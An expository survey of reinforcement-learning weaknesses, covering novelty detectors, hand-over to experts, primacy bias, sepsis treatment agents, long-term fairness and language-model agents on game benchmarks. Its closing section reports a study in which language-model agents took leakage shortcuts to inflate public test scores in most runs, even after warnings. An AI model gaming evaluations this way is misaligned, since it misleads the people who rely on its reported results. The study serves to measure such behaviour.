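### A single network that imitates an ensemble

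Random network distillation uses a network g with fixed random weights and trains a second network u to copy g's output on the training data. Because u was not trained on unfamiliar inputs, the gap between the two outputs should be large there. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, found that this can fail by chance. Even before training, the gap was small in some areas because the two random networks happened to give similar outputs there.

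The method also considers only the current input. An agent may be in a familiar state and about to take a familiar action that leads somewhere it knows nothing about. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, deal with this by training u on an artificial reward:

r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would take next. With this reward, g is by construction the correct value function, and u should recover it if the data cover everything the policy goes on to do. The uncertainty score is ½(u − g)².

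Suppose the policy passes through two familiar states and then takes an action that is not in the data. For that action, u and g are unrelated random numbers, say −0.4 and 1.0, so they differ by 1.4. Each update passes this difference back one step, multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.7, the difference is 0.98 one step earlier and 0.69 two steps earlier, so the score gives advance warning of the unfamiliar action.

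Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, the expected score equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks. A single network with M pairs of outputs gives estimates as reliable as those from M + 1 separate networks. Real networks are finite, so this is only an approximation. The variance in their formula depends on which states and actions the data contain, but not on the rewards. If the data cover a situation well but contain the wrong rewards, the score will be low even though the estimated value is wrong.

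### Why predicting the spread of returns is not enough

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the distribution of possible returns instead of their average. C51, one of the agents in the HackAtari study, works this way. In a Pong position that leads to a win half the time, it would learn to put half the probability on each result. More practice would make this forecast more accurate but not narrower, because the spread comes from the game. The spread is therefore mostly aleatoric uncertainty.

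A distributional network still outputs a distribution on an unfamiliar screen, and nothing in its training makes that distribution wide. Several such networks can form an ensemble, as in the example with four networks, but the estimate of epistemic uncertainty then comes from their disagreement rather than from their individual distributions.

### How researchers test a detector

Researchers usually test a detector by recording an agent in familiar conditions, changing something, and checking whether the detector's score rises. The most common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of new situations detected against the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged, at every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen new situation scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

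An operator cannot use AUROC alone to decide where to set the alarm. Many researchers also report how many familiar steps the detector flags when it catches 95% of the new ones, and how many steps pass before the first alarm.

Timing can distort all these measures. A detector's score may rise during every episode, perhaps because a robot's movements become harder to predict near the end. If researchers always introduce the change partway through, the detector can seem to detect it even though its score would have risen anyway. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) avoids this by comparing each step with the same step of an unchanged twin episode. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the benchmark used in that paper, this correction cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Without the correction,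 eight of the 15 detectors tested by Mittag and colleagues found a change in episodes where nothing had changed.

### From early comparisons to current detectors

The first comparisons favoured ensembles over dropout. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019), an agent learned to cross a small grid from left to right and then had to cross it from right to left. Ensembles gave higher uncertainty for the reversed task throughout training, but dropout sometimes gave higher uncertainty for the familiar one. A year later, in tests with a wider range of changes, ensembles reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 on a grid and 0.90 on a simulated moon landing, while dropout's highest scores were 0.74 and 0.48.

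In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. When they replaced the agent's entire input with random noise, ensembles and dropout detected the change poorly, while deep kernel learning and evidential networks detected it very well. The results are compatible, because moving a landing pad is a very different change from feeding an agent noise. Disturbed actions were the hardest change for all four methods to detect, probably because they can be seen only in what happens next.

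A model of the environment can detect that kind of fault. Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained agents per task. They introduced noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and a control that sticks. The table shows averages for five detectors. The ensemble in this study predicts next states, not values.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps | Microseconds per step |
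|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.86 | 35% | 27 | 2.9 |
| Error of one model | 0.91 | 24% | 12 | 0.6 |
| PEDM | 0.92 | 22% | 13 | 222 |
| ACTI | 0.96 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 |

ACTI, the researchers' own detector, compares how well one model predicts each step forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. A version with only the forward model did equally well on AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend that version. Most of the measured improvement came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 for medium-sized changes but added four steps of delay.

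Even the best result leaves many false alarms. If one step in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 13% of the rest, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be correct. The delay also matters, because at 20 steps a second, 11 steps take just over half a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time.

The four changes are also mainly equipment faults, and the study did not test a new kind of opponent or a new goal. ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 on two of the tasks when observations were delayed.

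### Can detection be guaranteed?

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee based on conformal calibration. The method trains five networks to compress each new state into a few numbers and rebuild it, given the previous state. The networks should rebuild common transitions well and rare ones badly. The method then sorts the errors from further steps in the training environment to set a threshold, and raises an alarm when all five networks' errors exceed it.

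The detector is guaranteed to catch at least a share 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05 and the threshold is set so that only 5% of errors on familiar transitions fall below it, which means the other 95% exceed it. Requiring the errors of all five networks to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, but if these errors were independent, the detector would still flag 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high rate of false alarms.

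The guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions are at least as hard to rebuild as familiar ones, because the threshold is set using only errors on familiar transitions. This assumption may be false. A robot with a jammed motor might hardly move, and a state almost identical to the last one could be very easy to rebuild. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold can also push detection below the guaranteed 95%.

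Conformal calibration is better suited to limiting false alarms. With one network and a threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on familiar steps, it would flag about 5% of familiar steps whatever the new situations look like, but it would not guarantee detecting any new situations.

The detector is useful even without the guarantee. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 on four tasks when the researchers changed physical properties such as gravity or disturbed the agent's actions. The better of two other detectors tested on both kinds of change scored between 0.66 and 0.80.

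### What is gained by handing over control?

A detector is useful only if someone or something can act on its alarms. If a failure is 100 times as bad as calling a person, the agent should call whenever the person would reduce the chance of failure by more than one percentage point. It should not call about an unfamiliar situation that it would handle well anyway.

Zanger and colleagues tested the simplest response, refusing a task. Their agents learned from the records of an expert that failed systematically in some cases, for example with doors on the north wall. At the start of each test, the agent rejected a fixed number of door colours, leaving those tasks undone, and then had to find a door of one of the remaining colours. On the largest grids, an agent that rejected colours at random scored 3.4 on average. Ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 networks scored 4.6, 6.1 and 6.5, and the new single-network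 method scored 6.7. Plain random network distillation scored only 2.3, worse than rejecting at random, because most of the tasks appeared in the records and so looked familiar.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto had the agent switch between controllers according to how familiar each one was with the current state. They trained four controllers to steer a moving point to a target, each from a different quarter of the area, and each was reliable mainly in its own quarter. When the program always used the controller with the highest familiarity score, the point reached the target from every starting position tested. This required running all four controllers at every step. A single controller trained on the whole area had also succeeded from everywhere inside it.

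*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test. An agent trained on easier tasks meets unfamiliar ones, such as more difficult CoinRun levels, and can give control to an expert and take it back at any step. For each step under the expert's control, α times the expert's average reward per step is subtracted from the total reward, so at α = 1 an agent that always defers scores about zero. The researchers averaged the results over several values of α.

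The agent never interacts with the expert during training, so the alarm threshold had to be chosen by simulation. A deliberately under-trained copy of the agent stood in for the agent, and the agent itself stood in for the expert.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and handing over at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple scores based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than a dedicated novelty detector in ten environments. This is surprising because those probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. One possible explanation is that an agent can need help in a state that looks familiar and manage without it in one that looks new.

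In ten environments, a hand-over policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better, which shows that much better timing was possible. Such policies usually worked best when given the screen as well as the agent's internal activations, which suggests that the agent's network holds little readily usable information about its own limits. The benchmark measures reward minus a penalty for help, so it does not show how many failures were prevented. The experts were also programs, whereas a human supervisor would need time to understand the situation before taking over.

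### Do people notice when they are out of their depth?

People can also be poor at judging when they are likely to be wrong. In the Ms. Pac-Man study of explanations, participants' confidence separated their correct answers from their incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.54, barely above the chance level of 0.5. This is not directly comparable with the detectors' scores, because participants were judging their own answers to an odd question, not whether a situation was new.

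People probably handle new situations best when driving, because a cautious driver can slow down to gain time without first deciding whether to hand over control.

People are easily misled when a new situation looks familiar. The players who walked straight to the princess missed the hidden rewards because the scene fitted a story they all knew. Agreement like theirs among the models in an ensemble would count as evidence that the situation was familiar.

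## How do an agent's data and early experience bias its decisions?

An agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its current policy determines what data it collects next. If it stops choosing an action, it gets no more evidence about that action and can't correct a value estimate that is too low.

### How one unlucky result can settle a choice

Suppose action A wins 80% of the time and action B wins 50%. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The agent tries each action once and from then on takes the one with the higher average.

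There is a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5) that A loses its only trial and B wins. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1. B's average will drift down towards its true value of 0.5, but after one win it can never fall to 0, so the agent never tries A again. After 1,000 games its estimate for A still rests on a single game, and it has scored about 300 points fewer than it would have by always choosing A.

The usual remedy is exploration. If the agent chooses at random in 10% of games, it tries A about once every 20 games. If it won the next two times it tried A, A's average would rise to 0.67, and the agent would switch back to A after about 40 games. It would still play B in 5% of games, losing an average of 0.015 points per game. That loss is small in a game, but a hospital that explored this way would give some patients the treatment that looks worse.

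### Early training that sticks

A neural network can also fail to learn from good data it already has. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

One experiment demonstrated bias from early experience using a simulated four-legged robot and SAC, a common actor-critic method. Normally the network updates once per step. Here, the agent collected 100 steps of experience, updated 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then trained as usual. After almost a million further steps, it still had not recovered.

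That training setup is unrealistic, but nine updates per step were enough to make an ordinary agent perform badly. A fresh copy of the same network, trained on this agent's stored experience, learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not use it.

Storing past experience makes the problem worse. If an agent draws one stored step at random after each new one, the expected number of times it will have drawn step t by step N is

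1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N ≈ ln(N / t)

After a million steps, the agent has trained on its experience from the 100th step, when it could barely move, 9.2 times on average, and on its experience from the 500,000th step 0.7 times. It has therefore trained about 13 times as much on the earlier experience.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues reset the last few layers of the network, or the whole network if it is small, to random values at regular intervals and keep the stored experience. The table gives averages over the middle half of the results, with the best training settings for each version.

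| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots, from positions and speeds | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots, from pixels | 569 | 762 |

Resets improved performance by 26% to 34%, though the 95% intervals for SAC overlap. They helped most when the agent updated often, and more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They had no major benefit on a running task that SAC had already mastered. Performance also collapses briefly after each reset, which would be unacceptable in a robot at work.

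The term "primacy bias" comes from psychology. People often generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones. Nikishin and colleagues cite work from 1961 in which people responded differently to the same information when its order changed. They did not test people on the robot tasks, so the comparison with humans is only an analogy.

### Why do networks lose the ability to learn?

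Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as a form of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, their explanations have shifted from early overfitting towards measurable faults in the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input and weights that grow too large.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task to find the cause of primacy bias. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports that the experiment traced the bias to value estimates that diverged early, when the agent had tried only a narrow range of actions. If so, primacy bias is partly a severe case of the estimation errors that Double Q-learning tries to limit. The question is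 still open, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

Bordne and Biedenkapp measure plasticity by giving a network a small random learning task and calculating

plasticity = (error before training − error after training) / error before training

Researchers added noise to the observations of three simulated robots. Random noise should average out over a long training run, but only if early and late experience count equally. Resets improved the final scores on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew with the noise. The researchers measured plasticity as the percentage by which the error falls, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 means 80% plasticity. On the easier task, noise sometimes preserved plasticity. In the hardest settings, diverging value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss. Each result averages only five runs, and the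 researchers did not directly test whether the agents gave early samples too much weight.

Two other recent results suggest that primacy bias depends on design choices. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that how widely a PPO agent spreads its actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) examines networks trained on one dataset after another and reports that harmful early data impaired later learning much less in large models than in small ones.

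### Learning treatment from hospital records

A hospital cannot let an untrained agent experiment on patients, so researchers train agents on records of what doctors did. The doctors' policy therefore determines the data. Researchers have studied the resulting problems most closely in sepsis, a disordered immune response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids, given through a drip, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

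Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Here is an invented example with 2,000 patients.

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet an agent that could not observe severity would learn to withhold the drug. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records include it, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity. Half the patients are mild cases, so if everyone received the drug, the death rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, compared with 30% if nobody received it.

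This correction fails if the confounder is missing from the records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that no statistical test can establish that the records include every confounder. For example, doctors may stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that intensive-care records have no label for this decision, so an agent that copies doctors could learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients who need them.

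When Gottesman and colleagues trained agents on sepsis records, the agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Minimal treatment had rarely been tried, so it looked better than aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. The agent in the two-action example made the opposite error by avoiding the untested action.

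The way researchers summarise patients' measurements also affects an agent's decisions. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy from the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known sepsis agent in their 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The agent recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. It uses a table instead of a deep network, but it faces the same data problems. They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 actions. They used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move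 a patient from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward, with +100 for survival and −100 for death.

To score such a policy without trying it, researchers give each recorded patient a weight:

w = product over all time steps of π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

Patients count heavily if their doctors happened to follow the new policy's recommendations. If the policy recommends exactly one action in each state, a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to 0. Suppose doctors choose the recommended action half the time and a stay lasts 13 time blocks, the average in Gottesman and colleagues' data. Only one patient in 2¹³ = 8,192 would receive the recommended action in every block, or about two of the 19,275 patients in that dataset.

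Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs usually beat the doctors under the AI Clinician's own scoring. They argued that the weights used in the scoring favour healthy patients who needed little treatment. A policy can also avoid being penalised for deaths by disagreeing with the doctors in hard cases, because those patients then hardly count towards its score. They also objected to dividing the data into four-hour blocks, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one block, which then shows a vasopressor alongside normal pressure.

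When Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), because Jeter's team used one-hour blocks and only patients who received both treatments. They accept that the scoring considers only the healthiest patients when it evaluates the no-drug policy, but argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, because it gives higher doses of vasopressors on average than doctors do.

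This answers the charge that the AI Clinician scores well by leaving patients untreated, but its evaluation still depends on patients whose doctors happened to choose what it recommended. More than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% or fewer matched in the other 237. The reply also reports that the model predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%, but this is little evidence of how the new policy would perform. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

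In *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, a deep Q-network for treating sepsis learned significantly different policies depending on the input measurements, the length of the time blocks, the reward and the random starting weights.

### A narrower question about vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, limited the agent to deciding each hour whether to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Its reward combined survival with short-term signs such as blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues had criticised the AI Clinician for leaving such signs out of its reward. The researchers trained the agent on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

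The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). For someone with a 40% risk of death, that odds ratio would mean a risk of 35%.

This comparison can adjust only for recorded differences between patients. To see how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result, the researchers calculated an E-value:

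E = R + √(R(R − 1))

R is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so R = 1/√0.81 = 1.11 and E = 1.46. A confounder that raised both the chance of matching the rule and the risk of death by 46% could therefore account for the whole association. By the same formula, raising both by about 27% would be enough to bring the edge of the 95% interval to "no effect".

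Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list important variables missing from the data, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so enough of these reductions could outweigh a death. The three simple rules did worse than doctors, but the rules started vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, which made them easy to beat.

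Two checks that used deliberately meaningless outcomes or treatments found no significant association, as expected. But the link with survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks, weighted the parts of the reward equally or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Earlier randomised trials of this type of drug found an average relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that includes 1 (no effect).

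The doctors were far less consistent across datasets than the rule: they started vasopressin in 47% of patients in one outside dataset and 20% in another, while the rule recommended it for 87% and 89%. Some of the doctors' variation may reflect differences between patients that are missing from the records. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

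*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial in which hospitals start vasopressin at either a low or a high dose of other vasopressors. The trial tests part of the question, whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, but it doesn't test the agent's rule itself.

### Fair at each step, unequal over time

Fairness usually means that groups get comparable decisions, such as equal loan approval rates, or equal approval rates among people who would repay. In a sequence of decisions, one can instead compare what happens to the groups in the long run:

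| E[G | group A] − E[G | group B] | ≤ ε

where G is the total benefit a person receives over time and ε is the largest gap that society will accept.

The two kinds of fairness can conflict. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points, a default lowers it by 30, and a bank lends to half of each group. In group A, 95% of borrowers repay, so their scores change by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = +8 points on average. In group B, 70% repay, and the average change is −2. Because only half of each group borrows, the group averages change by +4 and −1. The gap between the groups' average scores therefore grows by 5 points in one round, even though the bank approves both groups at the same rate.

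Stricter lending would not close the gap either. Suppose the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, and each borrower gains 6 points on average. If half of group A and a tenth of group B qualify, group A's average rises by 3 points and group B's by 0.6.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2018) that a one-step fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used simulations to show that single-step analysis fails to predict long-term results even in a simple lending model. In Eutopia's own lending simulator, rules based on equal opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access kept shrinking. A rule that measured fairness by people's outcomes avoided this, though the researchers do not present it as a universal solution.

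Aiming for long-term equality can also be unfair at first. In a simulation in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), which started from real credit-score data, the groups' chances of getting a loan differed greatly for the first 20 steps but ended up close together.

### The cost of being fair while learning

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define fairness by the actions themselves. An agent may never prefer one action to another whose long-term reward is higher:

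π(a | s) > π(a′ | s) only if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′)

where Q* is the true value under the best policy. If the actions are "lend to Ann" and "lend to Bob", the agent may not favour Ann if lending to Bob is better in the long run. The best policy satisfies this rule automatically. The difficulty is that the agent must also satisfy it before it knows which action is better.

An agent might face a chain of 20 decisions, each with two actions. One action moves it forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. Until the agent has evidence about which action is better, it has to choose each with equal probability. Its chance of reaching the reward on one attempt is therefore 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With 40 decisions, the chance is about one in a trillion. An ordinary agent, which doesn't have this restriction, could test the actions systematically and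 reach the reward far sooner.

Jabbari and colleagues prove that any agent obeying the exact rule can need time that grows exponentially with the number of states to learn even a roughly good policy. An approximate version avoids this exponential growth but lets the agent sometimes favour the worse action.

### How much is known about real groups?

Most evidence on long-term fairness comes from simulations, whose results depend on their assumptions. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that a very small advantage for one group can produce a lasting gap. *FairSense* (2025) simulates predictive policing, where more patrols in one area lead to more recorded crime there, and finds that detecting more crime outside the supposed hot spots is important for long-term fairness. Neither paper measures how large such gaps are in practice.

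The vasopressin study compared real patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race or age in the rule's recommendations or its apparent benefit. This is mildly reassuring, but the rule recommended the drug for 87% of patients, so there was little room for recommendations to differ between groups. One of the outside datasets included only 86 Black patients, and the study put everyone who was neither Black nor White in a single category with people of unknown race. No hospital had used the rule, so the comparison also cannot show whether a gap would develop once the agent's decisions began to shape the records.

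## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning share these weaknesses?

Unlike a Pong agent, a language model has already learned from a great deal of text when reinforcement learning begins. Developers reward it in two main ways. For open-ended requests, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. For mathematics and programming, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The earlier training on text might help with all the weaknesses described above, because the model has already learned what keys and opponents are, and can write notes and explanations. But the reward still depends only on whether the answer passes a check or how the reward model scores it, so the model can learn shortcuts as a Pong agent does.

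*Agentick* (Berseth and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of agent on the same 37 grid-world tasks. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for a hand-written expert program. PPO, trained from scratch on pixels, averaged 0.287 with a separate policy for each task and difficulty level, 148 in all, each trained for two million steps. GPT-5 mini, a small language model that had never practised the tasks and read the grid as text, averaged 0.309. It had the best score of any agent, 0.437, on the three tasks that test adapting to new rules and noise, while PPO led on tasks with several agents. On average, GPT-5 mini's prior training therefore helped about as much as PPO's practice on the tasks, though neither agent got a third of the way from random play to the expert.

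### Games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a much harder test of adaptation. It consists of 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects such as keys, so they lack some of the cues that helped people in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues.

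A model earns points for using few actions. Its score for a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for people who finished the level. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. The testers stop the model at about five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least 4% or so. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A model that slowly finished the first level of every game and nothing else would score about 0.04 / 15 = 0.27%.

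In March 2026, the best models scored about that much, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. It sent games that failed this test back for changes.

Part of the models' problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress its history when it grew too long. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

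The next models improved quickly on both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% on an adapted one that preserves its hidden reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a short list of logical rules and created its own shorthand for planning moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted setup by November. On the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reports scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

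The adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their recent thoughts, and it supplies no strategy for the games. By contrast, a program containing a strategy written by people raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used their private colour numbering in its reasoning without being told about it. The hidden games in the third test deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. Even so, the third test measures how fast a player learns something new, whereas HackAtari tests whether an agent that has practised one version of a game for weeks can cope with another. Nobody has tested Astra in that way.

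### Picking the best human players

People still score highest on a different set of unfamiliar games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 newly written text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch, rather than working hard, leads to promotion. Each model played most games five times in a row and the five hardest ten times, and could carry what it learned from one attempt to the next. The researchers repeated the whole series three times and put all scores on a common scale.

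| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Top three people | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Top five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

The best person beat the best model by 4.2 points, but Li and colleagues chose their top players by the same best-attempt score that they reported, which favours lucky players. Suppose ten people all have a true level of 70, and chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 82, which is 12 points above what that person would probably get next time. Li and colleagues could have avoided this by picking the top players on half the games and reporting their scores on the other half.

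The same objection applies to the models, since Opus 5.5 was the best of eleven, but its score averages three series, so luck had less influence. The top five people together did worse than both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and any other participants had lower best scores by definition. Opus 5.5's average attempt beat even the best person's by 7.5 points. The results suggest that an exceptional person can still find a better strategy than a model by the end, but they don't suggest that people in general are ahead.

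The top players tried more varied sequences of actions, repeated themselves less and recovered from setbacks more often, while models tended to stop exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one version of Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule after a combination failed. The rule excluded many other combinations, including one that would have worked. This resembles the agent that stops choosing the better of two actions after one unlucky loss, because a model that follows its own rule never tries the combinations that could prove the rule wrong.

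Keeping complete records of past attempts can prevent that. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had a best-attempt score of 63.3 with complete records, 61.6 when it wrote lessons for itself after each attempt, and 54.7 with no memory of past attempts. With Opus 5, however, written lessons led to a higher score (64.8) than complete records (60.9).

In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Models could learn more slowly in these games, and weaker models tended to slow down more. So a change of appearance still hurts a language model's performance, though far less than the red player hurt DQN's in Boxing.

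### Shortcuts a model can name

A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle cannot recognise this as a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language-model agents shortcuts that they could recognise. Each agent had to build a model that predicts a number or label from a table of data, and to improve the model's score on a public test. A second test, hidden from the agents, showed whether the improvement was real.

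In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. The number to predict was

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x is the list of measurements, β sets how much each one matters, and b is an offset peculiar to that source. An agent could learn β honestly. It could also look up other rows from the same source and take the average, which captures b as well. This works on the public test, which contains the same sources, and fails on the hidden one, which contains new sources. A second task had near-copies of test rows in the training data. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50%.

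The agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs, according to two language models that judged the work. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 took shortcuts most often, in 76.1% of runs. Kimi K2.5's rate was 20.8% overall, but 46.8% after excluding runs with no recorded experiment, which made up more than half of its total. The judges could see the hidden scores, which helps explain why their verdicts match those scores closely. In the two number-prediction tasks, the typical gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for runs they called cheating and 0.012 for the rest.

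It is debatable whether this is cheating when the instructions ask only for a high public score. A shop that wants to predict what its existing customers will spend should use their past spending, and the basic instructions didn't tell the agents that the sources would change. When Prasad and colleagues explicitly warned the agents against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources, the rate of shortcuts fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the warning.

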